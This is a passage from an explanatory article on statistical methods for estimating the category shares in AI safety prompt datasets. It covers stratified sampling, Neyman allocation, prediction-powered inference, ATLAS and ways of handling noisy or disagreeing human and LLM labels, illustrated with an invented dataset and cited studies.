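This formula assumes an infinite dataset. In a finite dataset, only the unread prompts contribute uncertainty, so the finite-population correction multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, where N is the size of the dataset. Here the correction would lower the requirement to about 1,980 checks. The figures below omit it unless noted, because it makes little difference when the dataset is much larger than the sample.

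### Sampling within each label group

Model-assigned labels can reduce the reading even if many of them are wrong. The auditor treats all the prompts with one label as a group, draws a random sample from each group, and combines the results:

estimated share = Σₕ (Nₕ/N) × (fraction of the checked items in group h that belong to the category)

Here Nₕ is the number of items with label h, which anyone can count exactly. Each sampled fraction is right on average for its own group, so the weighted total is right on average for the dataset. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this estimate the stratified human mean. The labels only determine which items people read, so a poor classifier makes the groups less useful but does not bias the estimate.

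One audit of the invented dataset might go like this:

| Label | Prompts | Checked | Found to be about weapons | Estimated weapons prompts in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5,495 | 571 | 2 | 19 |
| Hate | 2,885 | 207 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 1,175 | 132 | 1 | 9 |
| Weapons | 445 | 280 | 44 | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,190 | 47 | 98 |

The estimate is 98, close to the true count of 100. The weights are needed because the auditor read 63% of the prompts labelled weapons but only 10% of those labelled fraud. Without them, dividing 47 by 1,190 would give a weapons share of 3.9%.

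An auditor who checks only the flagged items can miss many faults among the rest. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory audit in which detectors screened 46,023 refrigerator compressors for faults. A reviewer examined 1,161 recordings, including 200 from the 41,451 compressors that had raised no alarm or other flag. In that group, 13.3% appeared to need action, or 4% to 10% after correcting for the reviewer's own mistakes. Even 4% would be about 1,700 compressors, while the reviewer's labels imply only about 950 among those with an alarm. Without the 200 unflagged recordings, the researchers could not have estimated how many faults the detectors missed.

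### Neyman allocation

The auditor also has to decide how many items to read in each group. If pₕ is the fraction of group h that belongs to the category, the standard deviation within the group is Sₕ = √[pₕ(1 − pₕ)]. With nₕ checks in each group, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = Σₕ (Nₕ/N)² × Sₕ²/nₕ

One more check in group h lowers this by about (Nₕ/N)² × Sₕ²/nₕ². If the reduction is larger in one group than in another, the auditor can improve the estimate by moving a check to the first group. No such move helps once the reductions are equal in every group, which happens when:

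nₕ is proportional to Nₕ × Sₕ

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. It gives the lowest variance possible for n checks, [Σₕ (Nₕ/N) × Sₕ]² ÷ n. For the weapons share, the sum in brackets is 0.0689, so getting a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 1,190 checks, less than half the number for a simple random sample. The finite-population correction reduces this to about 970.

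| Label | Prompts (Nₕ) | Truly about weapons | Standard deviation (Sₕ) | Nₕ × Sₕ | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5,495 | 0.36% | 0.060 | 331 | 571 |
| Hate | 2,885 | 0.17% | 0.042 | 120 | 207 |
| Self-harm | 1,175 | 0.43% | 0.065 | 76 | 132 |
| Weapons | 445 | 15.7% | 0.364 | 162 | 280 |

About three-quarters of the checks go to prompts without the weapons label, although the auditor would expect to find only three weapons prompts in those checks, because the classifier's 30 missed weapons prompts are scattered among 9,555 others. Weapons prompts are 43 times rarer in the fraud group than in the weapons group, but the standard deviation is only six times smaller because, for rare items, it falls with the square root of the fraction. The fraud group is also 12 times as large, so it gets twice as many checks.

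An auditor who trusted the fraud labels and read only 100 of the prompts labeled fraud would save little, because that group alone would contribute a standard error of 33 prompts no matter how many other prompts the auditor read.

Simpler allocations lose some or most of the benefit. Proportional allocation, which reads the same fraction of every group, would need about 2,220 checks, only 10% fewer than a simple random sample. Reading equal numbers from each group would need about 1,560. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found a similar pattern when estimating a model's score on a set of test questions. With five groups, squared error was 91% of that of simple random sampling under proportional allocation and 84% under approximate Neyman allocation.

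An allocation designed for weapons can still help with the other categories. These are the standard errors, in prompts, from 1,190 checks:

| Category | Simple random sample | Allocation designed for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 142 | 83 |
| Hate | 133 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 83 | 65 |
| Weapons | 29 | 20 |

### Planning without knowing the answer

Neyman allocation depends on the fractions that the audit is supposed to estimate. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that group sizes are usually known in advance but the variation within groups is not, and presents a method for learning the allocation during sampling.

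One solution is a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes an audit that first checks ten items in each group, then uses the results to allocate the remaining checks. If X of a group's m pilot items belong to the category, the audit estimates the group's fraction as (X + ½)/(m + 1). Without the added half, a group with no category members among its pilot items would appear to have no variation, so the formula would give it no further checks.

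Ten items give little information about a rare category, however. Suppose the pilot finds two weapons prompts among the ten prompts labelled weapons and none in the other groups. The formula then estimates the weapons fraction in each of the other groups at 4.5%, although the true fractions are all below 0.5%. The auditor would assign only about 9% of the checks to the weapons group instead of 24%, and would need about 1,525 checks in total.

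A pilot can also bias the final estimate if the auditor uses its results to set the quotas and then pools its labels with the rest. Liu and colleagues tested learned quotas on 19 question-answering systems. A cautious version, which stayed closer to quotas based only on automatic scores, had lower error than those score-only quotas for 17 of the systems. But its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On data about human preferences, the cautious version beat the score-only quotas in one of eight settings.

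An auditor can avoid this bias by fixing the quotas before reading any items. Error rates from another dataset can help set the quotas even if they don't carry over exactly. If they are wrong, the auditor will check too many items in some groups and too few in others, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

Choosing better groups can save more checks than choosing better quotas. Suppose a keyword search picks out 500 of the 9,555 prompts without the weapons label, and 25 of the 30 missed weapons prompts are among them. With three groups (labelled weapons, found by keyword and neither), Neyman allocation would need about 585 checks. The keyword search can be crude because people will read a sample from every group.

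With 571 checks in the fraud group, about one audit in eight would find no weapons prompts there. The confidence interval would then be too narrow unless the auditor added counts like those in the Lang-Reiczigel method.

### The difference estimator and prediction-powered inference

Labels can also enter the estimate itself. With a random sample from the dataset under audit, the formula for the difference estimator is:

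estimate = (1/N) Σ ŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

The first term is the share of the whole dataset that the classifier gave the label, and the second is the average correction in the sample. For the weapons share, ŷᵢ is 1 if the classifier labelled item i as weapons and 0 otherwise, and yᵢ is defined the same way from the reference label. Because the sample comes from the dataset, its average correction is an unbiased estimate of the correction for the whole dataset.

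Machine learning researchers know this method as prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the newer name, also identifies its estimator of an average as the difference estimator. The variance is:

variance = (1 − n/N) × Sₑ²/n

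Here Sₑ is the standard deviation of the corrections yᵢ − ŷᵢ. The difference estimator therefore needs fewer checks than a plain random sample only if the corrections vary less than the true labels do. This is true for fraud, where it needs 62% fewer checks. For weapons, 375 prompts need a correction of −1 and 30 need +1, so the corrections have four times the variance of the true labels. The estimator would need about 9,830 checks there for a standard error of 0.2 points.

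PPI++ avoids this loss with a tuning parameter, λ, that controls how much the labels count:

estimate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ + λ × [(1/N) Σ ŷᵢ − (1/n) Σ ŷᵢ]

Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. Mozer shows that the estimator with an adjustable λ is also an older method, the generalized regression estimator. When the sample is a small part of the dataset, the best λ for a yes-or-no label is the fraction of true members among items with the label minus the fraction among items without it. For weapons, that is 15.7% − 0.3%, or about 0.15.

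The next table compares the number of checks each method needs for the weapons share:

| Method | Checks for a standard error of 0.2 points |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count, with error rates from a random sample | 21,800 |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | 9,830 |
| Simple random sample without labels | 2,475 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2,220 |
| Label groups, proportional allocation | 2,220 |
| Label groups, equal numbers | 1,560 |
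| Label groups, Neyman allocation | 1,190 |

PPI++ and proportional allocation perform equally well because they use the same information. Proportional allocation ensures that the sample has the right fraction of prompts labelled "weapons", and PPI++ corrects for a sample that has too many or too few.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch and Maynez, 2024) shows that applying PPI within groups can give much tighter intervals than applying it to the whole dataset. But Liu and colleagues found that correction adds little once the groups are fine enough. They used three preference datasets with 648 to 2,870 items, along with the 19 question-answering systems, and in their main tests the auditor could see human labels for a quarter of the items. After they divided the items into ten groups by automatic score, the best fixed correction lowered the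 squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

They recommend starting with proportional allocation and no correction. They found that unequal allocation can increase the error if confident scores lead the auditor to check too few items from groups where human labels vary. That advice suits an average preference score better than a rare harm category, where proportional allocation reduces the number of checks by only a tenth. For weapons, checking equal numbers per group would be a safer starting point because it doesn't require guessing the error rates.

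### Tests of the correction methods

Kloos and colleagues compared five estimators for a single category. One of them, which they call the calibration estimator, uses the same formula as sampling within label groups, but the auditor draws one random sample from the whole dataset and sorts it by label afterwards. They calculated the typical error (root mean squared error) with 1,000 hand labels and a dataset of 300,000 items:

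| Estimator | Share 50%, sensitivity 70%, specificity 60% | Share 98%, sensitivity 97%, specificity 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 1.58 points | 0.44 points |
| Classify and count | 5.00 | 2.82 |
| Count minus its estimated bias | 3.81 | 0.63 |
| Adjusted count | 5.00 | 0.60 |
| Fractions within label groups | 1.51 | 0.36 |

In the first case, the classifier is so poor that using it barely improves the estimate. The second case is equivalent to estimating a category with a 2% share, and the within-group estimator is as accurate there as a plain random sample with about 50% more labels. Kloos and colleagues also proved that, with a large enough sample, the within-group estimator has a lower squared error than the adjusted count for any imperfect classifier.

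They found two exceptions to its general advantage. The random sample alone did better when there were few hand labels and the classifier was close to guessing. Classify and count could also do better if the classifier's errors happened to cancel. The comparison assumes that the hand-labelled items are a random sample of the target dataset, which an auditor can guarantee by drawing them at random from that dataset.

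*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that PPI has lower variance than the adjusted count in large samples unless the classifier is perfect. Its simulations used 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels, with true shares from 10% to 90%. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

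The same study used human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, with two OpenAI models as judges. Each of three comparisons had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods could use a tenth of them. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the adjusted count. A standard 90% interval from those 41 to 49 human votes alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' labels seem to have added nothing useful, even with PPI++.

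*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compares PPI with design-based supervised learning (DSL). DSL trains a model to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other features. It then corrects the predictions with the expert labels, giving more weight to items that were less likely to be selected. The tests used product reviews, newspaper articles, biographies and German tweets, with labels from three language models and a smaller trained classifier. The researchers repeated each test 250 times.

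The researchers used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable below that number. Averaged over all the datasets, DSL and PPI both had lower error than expert labels alone in almost every test, and DSL usually did better than PPI. But on the newspaper articles, DSL did worse than both PPI and expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. They estimated regression coefficients rather than category shares, and their outcome categories were balanced. The results are therefore a reason for caution when there are few expert labels, but they don't show which method is best for a rare category.

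### ATLAS and the freedom to stop

These calculations fix the number of checks in advance. An auditor may instead want to look at the interval as the work goes on and stop when it is narrow enough. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't reliable when used this way, because each one has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and an auditor who looks at the interval after every check has many chances to stop on one that misses.

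A confidence sequence gives an interval after each check, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value, so the auditor can stop at any time for any reason. Lin and colleagues based ATLAS, published in October 2026, on this idea. They developed it for the Kenyan wildlife records, where wrong labels had inflated the diversity score by 65%.

ATLAS first groups the records by submitted label. Before each check, it predicts how often the labels in each group are wrong, using the checks so far. It then picks a group at random, with higher chances for some groups than others, and an expert examines a random unread record from that group. For the overall rate of wrong labels, each check gives a new estimate:

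new estimate = predicted rate + [M ÷ (N × π)] × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 if the label was wrong and 0 if it was right. M is the number of unread records in the group, and π is the chance of picking that group. This is the difference estimator again, with a weight that offsets the groups' unequal chances of being picked. The new estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

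To get an interval, ATLAS tests every possible value of the rate with two imaginary bets, one that the true rate is higher and one that it is lower. After each check, it multiplies the pot for the first bet by 1 + λ × (new estimate − candidate value), where λ is the stake, and the pot for the second by the same expression with the plus sign changed to a minus. If the candidate value is correct, both bets are fair, and neither pot grows on average. The chance that a fair pot ever reaches 44 times its starting value is at most 1 in 44, or about 2.25%. ATLAS rules out a candidate when either pot passes that level. The remaining values form an interval with 95.5% confidence after every check.

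ATLAS chooses the next group with a version of Neyman allocation. It gives 70% weight to the number of unread records times their predicted standard deviation, and 30% to plain random sampling, so that early prediction errors don't leave a group unread.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 33,403 records that experts had already checked, revealing the experts' labels one at a time. Over 100 simulated audits, ATLAS needed a median of 603 checks to estimate the rate of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, compared with 4,021 for a method from 2020. Most of this reduction came from how ATLAS constructs its interval. Plain random sampling with the same interval needed 814 checks, so choosing the records more carefully reduced the number by another 26%. On three public datasets of images and text, choosing records this way reduced the number of checks by 4% to 19%.

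The saving depends on good predictions. When the researchers reversed the predicted ranking of the groups throughout the audit, ATLAS needed a median of 4,441 checks, compared with 1,775 for random sampling, though its intervals were still valid.

A margin of 2 points is also too wide for a category like weapons, because an estimate of 1% would be consistent with anything from 0% to 3%. An auditor could use ATLAS to estimate the weapons share by recording 1 for each weapons prompt and 0 for every other prompt. The published tests cover error rates, diversity, precision and F1, so they don't show how many prompts an auditor would need to check for a 1% category.

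### Bounding a diversity score

Unlike the share of wrong labels, diversity measured by Shannon entropy isn't a simple average over records. The effect of correcting one label depends on how common each category is, which the auditor doesn't yet know. ATLAS therefore bounds entropy with averages.

For the upper limit, it takes its best current guess of the category shares, r, and estimates the cross-entropy:

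Σᵢ sᵢ × log(1/rᵢ)

The average of log(1/r), where r is the guessed share of a record's true category, is never less than the true entropy, and equals it when the guess is right. Because the auditor fixes r before each check, every record adds a known amount once the expert has identified its category. Suppose the guess for the invented dataset is the labelled shares. Each fraud prompt then adds log(1/0.5495), or 0.60, and each weapons prompt adds log(1/0.0445), or 3.11. The average over the true categories is 0.956, which gives an upper limit of 2.60 for the effective number of categories. The true value is 2.54, while the uncorrected labels give 2.94. In a real audit the limit would be somewhat higher, because the auditor has to estimate the average from a sample.

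The lower limit is harder because cross-entropy can only overestimate entropy. ATLAS raises the lower limit to a given value only when the evidence is strong enough to reject every set of category shares that is still possible given the records checked so far and has entropy at or below that value. ATLAS designs its bets so that this check is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve without going through the sets one by one.

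These amounts also determine which records ATLAS sends to the experts. ATLAS gives more weight to a group whose records might belong to either a common category or a rare one, because the two add very different amounts to the score. Lin and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial dataset of 20 groups. In 16 of them, the true labels were uncertain, but every possible label added the same amount. ATLAS sent the experts no records from those 16 groups, because resolving their labels could not change the score.

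On the Kenyan records, ATLAS needed a median of 1,625 checks to estimate diversity to within 5%. Sampling that favoured uncertain labels, regardless of their effect on the score, needed 1,913, and random sampling needed 2,550. Two earlier methods did not reach that precision within 10,000 checks in any of the 100 simulated audits.

Lin and colleagues offer a Bayesian version for cases where 1,625 expert checks are still too many. It models the confusion matrix and assumes that records with the same submitted label have related error patterns at different camera stations, so a check at one station also informs estimates for the others. The model fills in the unchecked records 400 times with plausible true labels and calculates the diversity of each completed dataset. The spread of the 400 results gives the interval.

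The Bayesian version needed a median of 250 checks, or 500 with random sampling. When it reached the target precision, its interval contained the true diversity in 96 of 100 audits. But every interval up to that point contained the true diversity in only 71 audits. An auditor who uses this version should therefore set the target precision in advance and keep checking until the interval reaches it.

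## What if the human labels are wrong too?

Every estimate so far assumes the reference label is correct. But two people who read the same prompt often choose different categories, and an auditor needs to know why before deciding how to handle the disagreement.

Sometimes an annotator carelessly misreads a prompt or clicks the wrong box, and would choose differently on a second look. In these cases there is a right answer, and the annotator has an error rate just as a classifier does. But according to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), analysts can treat human errors as independent only if they come from inattention and not from a bias related to the text's content.

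Other disagreements remain after annotators recheck their labels. One annotator may consider a joke about a religion hateful while another considers it satire, and we can call one of them mistaken only if we have a definition of hate that settles the case. A prompt can also belong to several categories. For example, a prompt about a scam that sells fake gun permits could correctly be labeled as fraud or weapons. When definitions are contested or categories overlap, the dataset may have no single true distribution, because the counts depend on which labeling rule someone chooses.

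In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) reviewed their guard model's errors on five benchmarks and found debatable labels. One prompt, "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?", had the label "safe", which looks like a plain mistake. Accounts of sports injuries had the label "unsafe", and they call this a policy question without a clear consensus. Other prompts were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", cut from longer conversations that annotators had judged as a whole.

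The researchers conclude that raw scores may understate the model's performance. Their review can't show by how much, because they didn't count the debatable labels and they were judging their own model. They also read only the cases where the model and the label differed. If both were wrong in the same way, the benchmark counted the model's answer as correct, and fixing those labels would lower the score.

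### How human mistakes change the corrected count

Suppose human annotators miss 10% of weapons prompts and wrongly label 1% of other prompts as weapons. If they read all 10,000 prompts in the invented dataset, they would label 90 + 99 = 189 as weapons, although only 100 are. An auditor who treats these labels as correct would estimate the classifier's sensitivity as follows, assuming that the human and classifier errors are independent:

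(90 × .70 + 99 × .0379) ÷ 189 = 35%

The true figure is 70%. More than half of the prompts that the annotators label as weapons are about something else, and each time the classifier correctly leaves one out, the auditor records a miss. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, state more generally that ignoring a standard's false positives makes a new test appear to miss more cases, and ignoring the standard's misses makes the test appear to have more false positives.

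The next table adds a case in which the human errors fall on prompts that the classifier also gets wrong:

| | Perfect standard | Independent human errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons prompts according to the standard | 100 | 189 | 189 |
| Classifier's estimated sensitivity | 70% | 35% | 89% |
| Classifier's estimated false positive rate | 3.79% | 3.86% | 2.81% |
| Corrected count | 100 | 189 | 189 |

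The corrected count is 189 whether or not the errors coincide, because calibrating against these annotators estimates how many prompts they would label as weapons. A random audit sample also estimates what they would label, not how many weapons prompts there really are. If the annotators wrongly labelled 1.2% of other prompts as weapons, rather than 1%, their count would be 209, and the audit would support a false claim of at least 200 weapons prompts.

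Errors shared by the annotators and the classifier also make the classifier look better than it is. In a numerical example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the reference test detects only half of the patients who have the disease and gives no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% also has an apparent sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference test's, but 96% if the two tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. Something similar could happen in a safety audit if weapons requests disguised as fiction fool both the annotators and the classifier.

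The corrected share can be much further off when the calibration set has a different mix of categories from the dataset. Suppose the calibration set has 500 weapons prompts and 500 others, and the annotators' errors are independent of the classifier's. The annotators would mislabel 50 of the weapons prompts as other, and the classifier would label 35 of those 50 as weapons. The auditor would count these 35 as extra false positives and estimate the false positive rate at 9.9% instead of 3.8%. Correcting the invented dataset with these error rates would give a weapons share of −9%.

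If the auditor knows the annotators' error rates, the usual correction works on human labels too, which gives (1.89 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1) = 1.0%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends this to recover the classifier's own error rates, if the classifier's errors are independent of the annotators'. For a rare category, though, the auditor must know the human false positive rate very precisely. Assuming a rate of 0.5% gives an estimate of 155 weapons prompts, while assuming 1.5% gives 44.

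More hand labels of the same quality don't help. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) shows this for regression coefficients, which measure how strongly a feature is associated with an outcome. Correcting a language model's labels against noisy human ones pulls the coefficient towards its true value multiplied by the human ratings' reliability, the fraction of their variation that reflects real differences. With a reliability of 0.7, a true coefficient of 10 would become 7, and more hand labels would only make the estimate of 7 more precise.

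The study also used 10,489 television advertisements with 14,164 human annotations. Uncorrected model labels sometimes gave coefficients closer to a reliability-adjusted benchmark than human labels did, particularly for features that people disagreed on most. Because the benchmark is itself an approximation, this is weak evidence that the models were right, but better evidence that correcting towards human labels doesn't always improve results. The study's remedy requires a second, independent rater.

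### Two imperfect tests in two populations

Hui and Walter showed how to estimate error rates when no test is perfect. Their method applies two tests to everyone in two populations, where the disease is more common in one than in the other. The six unknowns are the share of people with the disease in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Within a population, people fall into four groups, depending on whether both tests are positive, only the first, only the second, or neither. Since the total is fixed, three of the four counts are free to vary. Two populations therefore provide six free counts, enough to solve for the six unknowns.

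Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, Mantoux and Tine:

| Population | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these counts alone, the method estimates that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and Tine 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture found similar miss rates, 3.0% for Mantoux and 3.3% for Tine.

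In a dataset audit, the two tests could be a human annotator and a classifier, and the two populations could be sources with different shares of weapons prompts. Each labeller must have the same error rates on both sources, and the shares must differ clearly. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the method can perform very poorly when the shares are similar. They also describe a version with three tests in one population, which has seven unknowns and seven free counts.

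The equations always have a second solution that swaps members and non-members. The auditor can rule it out by assuming that the labellers do better than chance.

The hardest condition to meet is that the labellers err independently given the truth. Among prompts that really are about weapons, knowing that one labeller missed a prompt must not change the chance that the other missed it, and the same must hold for false positives. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing, since both tests measure a skin reaction.

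### Estimating each rater's confusion matrix

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already published a method for several raters and any number of categories. It estimates the true labels and each rater's confusion matrix together:

1. Give each item a provisional true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Use these labels to estimate the category shares and each rater's confusion matrix.
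3. Use the shares and matrices to calculate the probability of each true category for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities instead of provisional labels, until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to category i is proportional to:

sᵢ × Πᵣ (chance that rater r gives the label it gave if the true category is i)

A reliable rater therefore has more influence than an erratic one. Averaging the final probabilities over all items gives the category shares.

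Multiplying the raters' chances together is correct only if the raters err independently. Suppose three language models each have the invented classifier's error rates for weapons, and all three label a prompt as weapons. If their errors are independent, the probability that the prompt is about weapons is 98%. If the models always make the same mistakes, the second and third labels add no information, and the probability is 16%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three annotators in which assuming independence leads to the wrong label even when every annotator's error rates are known exactly.

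### Language models share their mistakes

Language models' errors are probably not independent, because the models learn from much of the same text and developers often train one model on another's outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random picks would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

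Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the cost as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors]

Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method was right on 70.7% of these items and a simple majority vote on 72.0%, though Dawid-Skene did slightly better on another dataset.

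Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Using models from different developers helps only somewhat, because they still share many errors. Kohli found almost as much correlation between model families as within them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, mainly by reading their internal activity. In one version of the test, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted differed less, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, because that share also depends on how often each model errs.

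Correlations of this size can ruin an estimate for a rare category. Suppose two models with the invented classifier's error rates label two datasets, the invented one and another in which half the prompts are about weapons. With unlimited data, the Hui-Walter method would give these results:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Estimated weapons prompts (true count 100) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
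| 0.26 | 256 |
| 0.39 | 310 |
| 1 | 445 |

The equations fit the data perfectly in every row, so the fit can't reveal errors in the estimates. At a correlation of 1, the models never disagree, and the method treats both as perfect.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption for language models, which leaves a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) keeps a weaker form of the assumption. It suggests, among other things, using different model families, drawing each rater's instructions at random from a pool, and sorting the raters into at least three groups, so that only errors in different groups have to be independent. Adding human raters is probably more useful than adding a tenth model. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between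 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

### Counting items that belong to several categories

Better raters can't settle how to count a prompt with two categories. Consider a set of three prompts with no labelling errors: a phishing email (fraud), a scam that sells fake gun permits (fraud and weapons), and a message urging a member of a minority to self-harm (hate and self-harm). Their category shares depend on the counting rule:

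| Rule | Fraud | Hate | Self-harm | Weapons | Effective number of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One primary label: the method used | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 |
| One primary label: the gravest danger | 33% | 0% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Several labels, as a share of prompts | 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% | – |
| Several labels, as a share of labels | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Fractional labels | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 3.5 |

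The fractional rule gives each prompt a total weight of one, divided equally among its categories. Fraud gets 1 + ½ = 1½ out of a total weight of 3. When each prompt can have several labels, the categories' shares of prompts can add up to more than 100% (here, 167%), so the auditor can't calculate entropy from them directly.

For a minimum-count claim, it is usually best to count a prompt under every category that applies. Someone who wants to test how a model handles self-harm can use the third prompt whether or not it also involves hate. Under the fractional rule, a count of 200 could mean 200 prompts about self-harm alone or 400 that each involve one other category too. Fractional labels suit balance claims better, because the shares add up to 100% and a prompt with many categories counts no more than any other. A correction for classifier error has to follow the same rule as the count,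 so when prompts can have several labels, it treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question.

Published category shares don't always show how items that fit more than one category were counted. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,801 image-text pairs as balanced across nine categories, each with 7.4% to 14.8% of the total. The categories include illegal activities, fraud and economic damage, and an investment scam fits all three. Four annotators cross-checked the data but, as in *SafeAtlas-VL*, that doesn't settle how to count such items.

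### When people disagree about harm

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that each item has one true category, so it treats a minority opinion as a mistake. According to *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), this is appropriate when disagreement comes from error but not when the researcher wants to preserve the disagreement. One of the paper's test cases is DICES-350, a safety dataset in which more than 100 people rated each item.

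A majority vote has a similar drawback. Suppose a dataset has 2,600 prompts that everyone considers hateful and 800 borderline ones that 45% of people consider hateful. A large panel would label 2,600 prompts hateful by majority vote. If opinion shifts so that 55% consider the borderline prompts hateful, the panel's count rises to 3,400, while the average person's count rises only from 2,960 to 3,040.

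An auditor can instead report a result for each group of annotators. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) does this with a method called Perspective-Driven Inference. The method treats each pairing of a text and an annotator as a separate case, so two people can label the same text differently without either being wrong. A language model labels everything, and people label a small random batch. A second model then estimates which groups' labels the language model predicts worst, and the researchers collect more human labels from those groups. As in ATLAS, weights correct for the unequal chances of selection.

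They tested this on ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were, with 1,000 human annotations for each task. The methods could use 200 of them. People's ratings differed most by age. For example, two annotators aged 18 to 24 gave the comment "Still not as scary as autism" the highest offensiveness rating, while most of those aged 45 and over gave it the lowest. This table gives the average errors in percentage points:

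| Method | Offensiveness, age 50+ | Offensiveness, all age groups | Politeness, age 50+ | Politeness, all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with a few examples | 24.5 | 14.2 | 16.3 | 7.5 |
| Human labels chosen uniformly (PPI) | 5.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 5.2 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 7.1 |

On offensiveness, most of the improvement came from using human labels at all. Choosing them adaptively reduced the error for people over 50 but increased the average error across age groups. The differences between the two sampling methods are small and based on only 20 trials. Telling GPT-5.2 to answer as a person from a given group was no substitute for human labels, with an error of 28.4 points for people over 50.

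An auditor could also compare groups that aren't demographic, such as lawyers and content moderators, or speakers of different languages, and report how many prompts each group would label as hate. But people within a group also disagree, and each additional group leaves fewer labels for the others. In the researchers' simulations, adaptive sampling beat uniform sampling only when people labelled at least 20% of the items, which would mean 2,000 prompts in a dataset of 10,000.

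A written adjudication rule lets auditors settle on a single count. Under such a rule, a joke about a religion might count as hate only if it demeans the believers, and a prompt might count towards every category it fits. Two auditors who apply the rule should get similar counts, and a builder who dislikes the result can challenge the rule instead of hundreds of separate labels. Without a rule, a claim of "at least 200 hate prompts" is too vague for anyone to show that it is false.

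A rule can also hide a contested choice. If its author decides that the 800 borderline prompts aren't hate, a reader who sees only the count of 2,600 can't tell that nearly half of people would disagree. That matters to a developer who uses the dataset to test a model intended for people who consider those prompts hateful.

The auditor can use the rule for the main count and still publish each annotator's original label, as Lambros and Wilson did with their blind labels. This requires at least two independent labels for some of the prompts. It also helps to have annotators relabel some prompts a few weeks later. Those who change their answers were probably careless or unsure, while two annotators who repeat their conflicting answers probably disagree about what counts as harm.

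## How should a coverage claim be tested and reported?

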